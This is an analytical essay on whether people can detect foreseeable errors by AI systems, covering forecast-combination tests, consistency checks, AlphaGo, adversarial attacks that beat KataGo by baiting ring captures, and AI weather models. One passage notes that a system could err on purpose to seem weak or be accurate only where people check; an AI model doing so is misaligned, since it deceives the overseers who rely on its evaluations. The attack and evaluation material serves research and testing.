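Fitting a line to the system's own forecasts misses errors that people can see using other knowledge. For example, the deckhand uses the weather to notice that Ines guesses high on wet days. A combination test includes such knowledge by mixing human forecasts with the system's and checking whether accuracy improves.

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined forecasts of airline passenger numbers in 1969. Four years later, Granger and Paul Newbold turned the method into a test. They called a forecast "conditionally efficient" relative to another if combining it with the other does not significantly improve it.

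Suppose that the system's errors and the human's both average zero, with standard deviations sA and sH and a correlation of r. If the mixture gives a weight of w to the human and 1 − w to the system, the variance of its error is

(1 − w)² sA² + w² sH² + 2w(1 − w) r sA sH.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (sA² − r sA sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r sA sH).

The top line is zero only if r = sA / sH, so the human adds nothing at exactly one correlation. The table shows the results when the standard deviation of the errors is 6 for the system and 10 for the human. On its own, the system has an error variance of 36.

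| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Error variance of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26.5 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 32.8 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 36.0 |
| 0.8 | −30% | 32.4 |

If the human's and the system's errors have a correlation of 0.6, the human's forecast is like the system's with random noise added, so combining the two does not improve on the system's forecast. At 0.3, the best weighted average gives the human's forecast 18 percent of the weight, even though it is much less accurate, because the two often go wrong on different questions. At 0.8, the human tends to make the same mistakes as the system, but larger ones. When the system's forecast is 6 too high, the human's is on average 8 too high, so people can improve the system's forecast by moving it away from the human's.

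If the human and the system are equally accurate, the best mix gives their estimates equal weight. This reduces the error variance to (1 + r)/2 of the variance of either estimate alone, where r is the correlation between their errors. Mixing then helps unless the errors are perfectly correlated.

The best weight also has a simpler form,

w = ½ × (1 − D / V),

where D is the human's average squared error minus the system's, and V is the average squared difference between their forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, D is 100 − 36 = 64 and V is 100, which again gives 18 percent. This version works for Brier scores too, and it does not require either forecaster's errors to average zero. The human adds nothing only if D equals V, meaning that the human's score is worse by exactly the average squared gap between the two sets of forecasts.

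Small contributions are hard to detect. If the human's forecasts deserve 18 percent of the weight, a test on about 80 forecasts has a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they deserve 5 percent, the test needs about 1,600 forecasts for the same chance, and the mixture would reduce the error variance only from 36 to 35.8. A combination test that finds nothing therefore shows, at best, that these particular people could not have helped much.

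### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The score on each question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and q is the probability the professionals gave it. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1 percent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03, or about 18 percent less.

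Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led the next round by only 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Bots finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup, and AFP covered the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

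ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it compares them with newer systems using a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable over time.

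Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and rarely updated their forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives this objection some support. The average forecast of its group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market, yet an earlier study had found that such a group could match a human crowd. The paper attributes the difference to how the people worked. In the earlier study people answered separately, whereas traders bet repeatedly and respond to news and to one another.

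Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that copies traders could pass a combination test against them, because their knowledge is already in its forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Alexander, writing on 19 November, still cited the July result.

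None of these results shows that the bots are efficient relative to people. A true tie would show that they are not, unless both teams always gave the same forecasts. The teams often disagreed. The professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The 95 percent interval implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is the gap when one team gives the actual outcome 60 percent and the other gives it 50.

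When two forecasts differ, their average always scores better than the midpoint between their scores. So if the teams are equally good over many questions, averaging their forecasts will beat the bots alone. The spring data do not establish that the teams are equal, since the interval also includes a bot lead of up to 2.37 points. If the bots' lead is big enough, they might gain nothing from the professionals. Scores can also be close because nobody can predict the events well.

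### What mixing has shown

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. This amounts to predicting that human forecasts would still receive some weight in a combination test.

Alur and colleagues ran such a test with prediction markets instead of individual forecasters. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as their joint estimate of the event's probability. Alur and colleagues looked for the weights, between 0 and 1, that gave the mixture the best Brier score, and tested the mixture on each question using weights fitted to the other questions.

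| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Best weight on the market | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 67% | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 14% | 0.079 |

On the larger set, the mixture beat both the AI and the market, so neither was efficient relative to the other. On the smaller set, the mixture did worse than the AI alone, as one would expect if the traders had nothing to add. But the smaller set has so few questions that the 95 percent interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 58 percent. The AI's score of 0.075 also matches the paper's result for a version that had seen the market prices. The version without them scored 0.085, so the traders' prices evidently helped.

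In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested newer models on questions that opened in September 2026. They saved search results while the questions were open and later gave every model the same evidence. All the models had worse Brier scores than the market. Mixing in the market price improved the models' estimates, so those estimates contained errors that the price could correct. No mixture scored better than the market price alone, so the models' estimates did not help correct the price.

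Ji (2026), in *Competence-Gated Pooling of Language Models and Priors for Event Forecasting*, studied when a model can improve a forecast from another source, such as a market, a crowd or a statistical method. Over 2,357 questions, setting the model's weight separately for each domain improved the Brier score from 0.0771 to 0.0732, but it produced no significant gain on ForecastBench's market questions. Ji also found that models' stated confidence does not reliably show when they are more accurate than the other forecast, so testers have to estimate the weights from outcomes.

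Mixing can also fail because testers use the wrong weights. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which people and language models evaluated new ventures. Under standard rules for combining rankings and scores, the best human and the best model together did worse than that model alone. The human's judgments might still have helped with a different weight. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, giving the human half the weight raises the error variance from 36 to 43, but giving them 18 percent lowers it to 32.8.

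Human forecasts could keep a small weight in a combined forecast even after people fall well behind the models, if people make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model to a group improves the group's forecast little. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

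### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30 percent of the days they give a 30 percent chance of rain, on 80 percent of the days they give an 80 percent chance, and so on. A perfectly calibrated forecaster may still give no information about which days will be wet, for example by forecasting a 40 percent chance every day in a place where it rains on 40 percent of days.

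In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, including how often it rains, can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. Every forecaster who follows a fixed rule will be badly calibrated. But a forecaster can pick at random between 49 and 51 percent, and if the weather does not depend on the pick, rain is equally likely after either forecast. If it rains on about half of such days, both forecasts are nearly right. If it rains more often, the forecaster moves to a higher pair.

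Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. If a test has a fixed number of forecasts and rules that the forecaster knows in advance, and someone who knows the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can almost certainly pass it too by using a suitable random strategy. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system knows much, and other people may easily foresee its errors by using what they know.

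Testing two forecasters against each other avoids this problem. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, unless their forecasts are close nearly all the time. The test compares the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 percent each day, and the informed forecaster says 80 percent while the other says 50 percent. If it rains on 24 days out of 30, the informed forecaster has given that sequence 1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶, or about 325, times as much probability as the other.

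This helps more with a margin definition than with efficiency, because it shows which forecaster knows more. The theorem assumes that one forecaster knows the true probabilities, so the other has nothing to add. When neither knows them, the loser may still know something the winner missed, and testers need to combine the two sets of forecasts to find out.

### Errors that show before the outcome

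The tests so far need outcomes, which people may not learn for decades or, as with the number of atoms in a star, may never learn. People can instead use *consistency checks* to find answers that cannot all be right. Suppose a system gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and, when asked the reverse question, a 50 percent chance of not happening. The two forecasts add up to 110 percent, so people can tell that together they are 10 points too high without knowing anything about the event.

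They can also correct the error. Taking 5 points off each forecast gives 55 and 45. The two Brier scores then add up to 0.405 instead of 0.41 if the event happens, and 0.605 instead of 0.61 if it does not. The correction improves the total score either way, although nobody can say which of the original forecasts was further off.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, proposes testing superhuman systems by checking whether their outputs are consistent. The researchers found that a chess program gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then better again, though a record can't get worse. A model that judged bail cases granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. People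 can see that something is wrong in each case without expertise in chess or law.

A consistency check that finds a correctable error shows that a system is not efficient, but a system can pass such checks and still be badly wrong. For example, someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question always gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100 percent, yet people who know anything about the subject could improve most of those answers. Developers can also train a system to pass published checks, so testers need to keep inventing new ones.

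These tests all examine a system's reported estimates, which may differ from its internal ones. Alur and colleagues found that models often gave a 95 percent probability to events that were already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They suspect this comes from training on people's ratings of the models' answers. Such a forecast contains a foreseeable error even if the model's internal estimate is more accurate. A system could also make errors on purpose to seem weak, or mislead people by being accurate only on questions they would later check.

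Only a system's reports matter to someone who just wants good forecasts. But Yudkowsky's predictions about what a powerful AI would do depend on its beliefs, which may differ from its reports. A foreseeable error in the reports therefore does not show that the AI would make the same error when choosing how to act.

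## Can people test whether a better strategy exists?

A system's choices are harder to test than its forecasts, because a choice is good or bad only in relation to an aim. According to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, minds that start with the same information tend to agree as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to predict. But two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war work towards opposite results.

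If nine strong forecasting systems give rain an 80 percent chance and a tenth gives it 30 percent, the tenth has probably made a mistake. Testers can't use disagreement in the same way to check strategies, because a system that chooses a different plan from nine other strong systems may have a different goal.

### A mistake or a different aim

Nobody can call a system's plan a mistake without assuming what the system is trying to achieve. A plan that looks bad may contain an error or serve a different aim, or the critic may have missed something. Economists face the same joint test problem with markets.

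AlphaGo shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a good move. It plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. When it was ahead, it often made late moves that gave up points, which commentators read as slack play. Andy Okun, who reported on its May 2017 match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie, wrote that professionals had noticed its "tendency to play slowly when ahead". In the first game of that match, it let Ke come within half a point.

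These moves fit the way AlphaGo was trained. Its developer, DeepMind, trained it to win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by 20. Suppose one move gives AlphaGo a 95 percent chance of winning, usually by 2 points, and another gives it a 90 percent chance, usually by 12. A player who wants the largest lead might choose the second move, but AlphaGo should choose the first. If both moves are certain to win, the larger lead has no extra value, so AlphaGo can give up points and gain nothing in return without making a mistake by the standard it was trained on.

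A different aim cannot explain every strange move. In *Challenge Match*, Fan, a professional player, describes a harder case from the fifth game against Lee. Many live commentators had already found a strong continuation for AlphaGo, but it played an exchange that killed one of its own groups of stones. Fan calls this choice foolish from the perspective of a person looking for the best move. But AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning barely changed. Losing the group also made a large gain possible elsewhere on the board, and ten moves later the estimate was above 70 percent.

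AlphaGo's win does not show that the exchange was good. Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game early. He also suspects that the unexpected gain made Lee overconfident and led to his worst move. The steady estimate is weak evidence too, because it came from the program whose judgement was in question. Even DeepMind's chief executive was unsure at the time about an early move in the same game, which Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative and effective.

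In other games the critics would have been wrong. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes one in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, despite a Go proverb that playing there leads only to defeat. Most players would have rejected the idea at once, because the stones secured only 4 points of territory and strengthened the opponent. But the six stones also kept the opponent's stones apart, and AlphaGo later gained a winning advantage.

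### Any behaviour is optimal for something

If people may choose the aim after seeing what a system did, they can excuse anything. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for doing so. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define the utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

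Suppose a robot only twitches, and its score, U, is the number of times it twitches. If it twitches 1,000 times, it scores 1,000, and any plan that replaces one twitch with something useful scores at most 999. Nobody can think of a better strategy by this standard, so the robot is instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity. If the score were 1 − U instead, the same twitching would be the worst possible behaviour.

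Rohin Shah argues that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. He was responding to the claim that a superintelligence must pursue goals because it will look to people as if it maximises expected utility, and he accepts that people should not expect to notice incoherence in such a system. His objection also applies to instrumental efficiency, because Arbital's definition ranks strategies by the system's "own preferences". If those preferences can be inferred only from the system's behaviour, every system counts as efficient.

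One possible reply is to restrict which utility functions count. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them and decides that they are sour. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher gets the grapes and later offers them to him for almost nothing, and he refuses. He either wasted energy on jumping or missed a bargain. Observers can see the mistake without knowing exactly how much he likes grapes, much as they can see that two forecasts contradict each other before they know the outcome.

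Rohin Shah's recipe could also make the fox's behavior count as optimal, using a utility function that rewards leaping first and refusing later. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by requiring a utility function that is simple and does not change over time. The restriction is sensible, but someone has to decide how simple the function must be and rule out that the fox learned something about the grapes before refusing them.

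Another reply is that capable systems will not behave like the twitching robot. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure to be coherent pushes AI towards consistently making favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah himself agrees that nobody would build the robot. But even if every advanced AI has a recognisable goal, testers still need to know what it is.

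### Fixing the aim in advance

The best way to keep the definition from becoming empty is to fix the system's goal before looking at its choices. The rules of a game do this. In chess, a win is better than a draw and a draw is better than a loss, so a robot that only twitches plays badly, because it will lose on time. Arbital can therefore meaningfully call a chess program efficient relative to an ordinary player.

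Outside games, people can test whether a better strategy exists by assigning a task. Suppose a courier firm tells a program to deliver as many parcels as possible each day, and a dispatcher finds a route that delivers more. The firm then knows that the program has failed at its task, even if it doesn't know what else the program may have been optimizing for.

Yudkowsky's predictions about a powerful AI depend on the AI's own aim, which may differ from the task it was assigned. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers have no simple way to score whether an AI is pursuing the goal they intended. An AI that does badly at an assigned task may be incompetent, or it may be competently pursuing a different aim.

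Testers can better distinguish a blunder from a move that serves a different aim by inferring the system's aim from some decisions and testing it on others. A Go program designed only to win can safely give up points when it is far ahead, but not when the game is close. If it also gives up points in close games, the aim of winning doesn't justify those moves. The testers must settle on an aim before they look at the second set of decisions, or they could revise it to explain away every apparent blunder.

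### How many games a test takes

Even with a fixed aim, chance can hide a better strategy. Suppose a system wins 60 percent of its games against a certain opponent, and a person proposes a strategy that would win 62 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers need to play each strategy about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300 times.

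The first bracket sets the significance level and the chance of detection. The second measures how much luck affects single games. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games.

| Win rate of the human strategy | Games needed with each strategy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,470 |
| 62% | 9,300 |
| 61% | 37,500 |

A computer that plays one game a minute could finish the 18,600 games needed to test the 62 percent strategy in 13 days, while a person playing one game a day would need 51 years. If the person proposes only a single move, the same program should play out the rest of the game after that move and after the system's move, so that the test doesn't also count the person's later mistakes.

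Playing one game with each strategy gives almost no evidence of which is better. The better strategy wins and the other does not 24.8 percent of the time, and the reverse happens 22.8 percent of the time.

### Decisions taken once

People cannot test whether a better strategy exists for a decision that will never recur, such as whether two particular companies should merge. If they merge and prosper, they might have prospered more apart. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress that nobody can observe the outcome of the option not taken. They see this as a reason to doubt that current kinds of AI will outperform people at such decisions, but it also makes it hard for people to prove that an AI chose badly.

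Data from similar cases can help, but more of the same data may not. Suppose researchers give drug A to 1,000 patients and drug B to another 1,000, and 200 patients in each group leave before anyone records whether they recovered. Of those who stay, 520 recover on A and 560 on B. Depending on what happened to the missing patients, the true recovery rate is between 52 and 72 percent for A and between 56 and 76 percent for B. A trial a hundred times larger with the same dropout and recovery rates would leave the same ranges. Researchers often assume that the missing patients resemble those who stayed, which makes B better by 5 points, but that conclusion depends on the assumption.

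People can still prove that some choices are mistakes. An option is *dominated* if another is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. Suppose a town wants to minimise its costs. It can build a high flood wall for £8 million, which prevents all damage, or a low one for £3 million, which would let a great flood do £10 million of damage. A contractor also offers a £9 million wall that is no better than the high one. The contractor's wall is dominated, so choosing it would be a mistake whatever the chance of a flood.

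But the choice between the high wall and the low one depends on the probability of a great flood. The low wall has an expected cost of £3 million plus £10 million times that probability, so it is cheaper if the probability is below 50 percent. Someone who thinks that a system should have chosen the high wall is disputing its estimate of the flood risk. Dominitz and Manski note that nearly all researchers agree on eliminating dominated options, but that there is no single best way to choose among the rest when the odds are unknown.

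### When the experts' answer is wrong

All of these tests rely on people to recognise a better answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that people can get this wrong even when the task is exact. The researchers gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation.

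Astra's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. The researchers and the experts rechecked those solutions and found subtle errors in them. After the experts corrected the errors, all of those answers from Astra were right.

The remaining failure is less clear-cut. The problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that produces it. The person who set it had started from the equation, and the solution stretches the meaning of some terms in the question. None of the five systems solved it. Astra may have lacked the necessary skill, or it may have interpreted the question more strictly than the setter intended.

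Other physics tests contain many more false alarms. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that an OpenAI model had apparently got wrong on every attempt. In three sets of questions from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to a faulty question, official answer or grading program, and the other four to the model. Many of the faults were mechanical, such as a grading program that gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was the equivalent expression √6P/18. But in a set of undergraduate questions, the question or official answer was at fault in 18 of 22 cases.

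An expert's disagreement with a strong system is therefore a reason to check both answers, but it is only weak evidence of an error until someone checks. In physics, people can usually settle the disagreement by reworking the calculation. They cannot check a thirty-year industrial plan this way, although experts are about as likely to be wrong about the plan as about the physics.

But people should not dismiss every objection. Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Weaker systems made mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. Checking only the disagreements would also miss any error that both the expert and the system made.

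### What a margin test needs

The margin definition also needs a measure of success, but people can measure success on assigned tasks without knowing what the system wants. Nobody gets 49 of 50 such calculations right by accident, so the score shows that Astra can do them, whatever its aims. A low score would be harder to interpret because the system might have been pursuing something else, in which case its lead could be larger than it looks. In a test of efficiency, people who don't know the system's aim can mistake a good strategy for a blunder or excuse a bad one.

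A poor measure can understate a lead. AlphaGo beat Ke by only half a point, but according to Okun, that version had already won 60 games in a row against top professionals. DeepMind estimated that it could give the version that beat Lee a three-stone head start. AlphaGo's aim was to win, so its record of wins was a better measure of its strength than its lead on the board.

Assigned tasks also leave out the choice of what to work on. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting but are far from agreeing. In the team's experience, AI systems that propose new problems dwell on details that people find dull. The team could grade the 50 calculations against a correct answer, but has no correct answer for which problem a physicist should tackle next. Without an agreed measure, physicists cannot tell how far a system is ahead of them at choosing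 problems, or prove that it chose a bad one.

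## Can a system far better than humans still make errors they can foresee?

Go has an agreed measure of success, so people can tell how far a program is ahead of them and also show that particular moves are mistakes. A program can be far ahead and still make such mistakes, since Arbital's scale allows for an AI that is far stronger than people but has strange weak spots.

Researchers found such a weak spot in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move and generally plays better the more positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

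### How people beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could look up which moves KataGo's neural network favoured in any position. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

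The attacker is a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones, then capturing the ring by occupying every empty point next to it. A human would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

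KataGo therefore fails both of Yudkowsky's conditions, because someone who recognises the ring in time can say that the estimate of 99 percent is too high and can name a better move.

People can use the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the attacker's games. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by somebody else. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the method against several strong programs. A machine's search found the method they all use, so whether it counts as human knowledge depends on how one defines the comparison group.

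### Repairs that did not hold

Some weak spots are easy to remove. Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early and lose on points. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The ring weakness has been much harder to fix. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with such an attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

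In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. They wanted a program that "does not make mistakes that humans can easily correct", which is close to instrumental efficiency at Go. For the second repair, they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle nine times. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause. They tested each repair by training attackers against the resulting program.

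| Program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo at the end of 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table captured rings, which differed in size or in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training on some of them did not teach the programs to handle the rest. Another attacker found a new weakness by getting the end-of-2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move.

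Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these programs learn. A program that practises against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits the other's mistake.

A weakness of this kind hardly affects average results. Suppose a program wins 95 percent of its games but always loses the one ordinary game in 10,000 that a ring decides. Fixing the fault would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Testers would need to play about 75 million games with each version to detect that gain by counting wins. But an opponent who knows about the fault can create a ring in almost every game.

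### Weather that breaks records

A weather model's weak spots matter only when rare weather happens, because nobody steers the atmosphere towards them. Physics-based models use equations to calculate how the air will move, and those equations apply to record temperatures as much as to ordinary ones. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they might do badly when the weather is more extreme than anything in their data.

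Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted as a record any value in 2018 or 2020 that was more extreme than all values from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

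The AI models mostly beat HRES on average, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low on days of record heat and too high on days of record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the previous record.

The comparison picks out days by their outcome, which can make even a perfect forecaster's errors seem to have a known direction. Suppose such a forecaster expects 38°C tomorrow, the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the local record is 40. The record has a 16 percent chance of falling. When it does, the temperature averages about 41, so the forecast looks about 3 degrees too low. On the rarer days that pass 42, the forecast looks almost 5 degrees too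 low on average. Nobody could have improved the forecast, because the errors average zero over all days of this kind and nobody knows beforehand whether the record will fall. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the study.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the old record. HRES still did better. This is fairer evidence that HRES captured something the AI models missed, but it doesn't establish the direction of the AI models' errors.

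Zhang later helped examine how much the choice of score matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the records each model forecast in 2022, from one to ten days ahead. For every 100 heat records that occurred, GraphCast forecast 60, Aurora 38 and Pangu-Weather 37, while HRES forecast 152. About 65 percent of the heat records HRES forecast were false alarms, compared with 29 percent for Aurora.

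Even the low counts are not necessarily errors. The perfect forecaster who says 38 never forecasts a record on such days, although a record falls on 16 in 100 of them. Saying 38 is a mistake as a prediction of whether the record will fall, but not as an estimate of the average temperature to expect. AI models of this type are trained to reduce average error, so they tend to forecast that average.

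Biegert and colleagues also calculated how much refitting each model's forecasts to what had happened would improve its score. At longer ranges, HRES, the physics-based model, would have improved much more than any of the AI models, so by this measure it had the larger correctable errors. However, the score penalises false alarms more than misses, which favours the AI models.

### Models that give probabilities

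Newer AI models produce many forecasts instead of one, so people can use them to estimate the probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

AI weather models have mostly not made such errors with record heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. It scored forecasts for every day of 2022, whether or not a record fell. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for record heat 24 percent better than the ensemble's. Its probabilities were also nearly right overall, with 97 records occurring for every 100 they implied. For every 100 records the ensemble's probabilities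 implied, 148 occurred, so anyone who knew its past performance could have raised those probabilities.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI models generally forecast record heat and cold better, but they found different biases. They looked at heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble forecast eight times too many such cases, and WeatherNext 2 forecast about a third too few. These figures are uncertain because only 28 cases were this extreme. For equally extreme wind ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast more than five times as many cases as occurred.

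The two teams used different reconstructions of the weather that often disagree. According to Wessel and colleagues, one contains 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. A forecaster who wants to correct a model's bias must therefore first decide which temperatures to trust. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat.

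### Storms missing from the training data

Cyclones provide clearer evidence of errors that people could have corrected in advance. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet for *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version without any samples containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which removed about a quarter of the data. For another, they removed a quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones. They then tested the versions on all 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

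Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, and in these data Category 5 begins at about 970 hectopascals. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. On ordinary weather it was as accurate as the other versions.

The version trained with random samples removed did fairly well on the same storms, so hindsight cannot explain this failure. Someone who knew what the training data lacked could have predicted the direction of the error before each storm. But this gap was deliberate, and a smaller gap did less harm. Versions that lacked strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, could still forecast some of the strongest storms there, apparently by learning from strong cyclones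 in the other ocean.

Ordinary AI models have a similar bias. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI models tend to "dramatically underestimate" the intensity of cyclones, although they forecast cyclones' paths better than physics-based models do. After the researchers added a simple correction to one model, its forecasts of wind speed and central pressure competed with the best in operational use, from 12 hours to seven days ahead. This is close to a direct test of whether a model makes errors that people can foresee, and the uncorrected model did.

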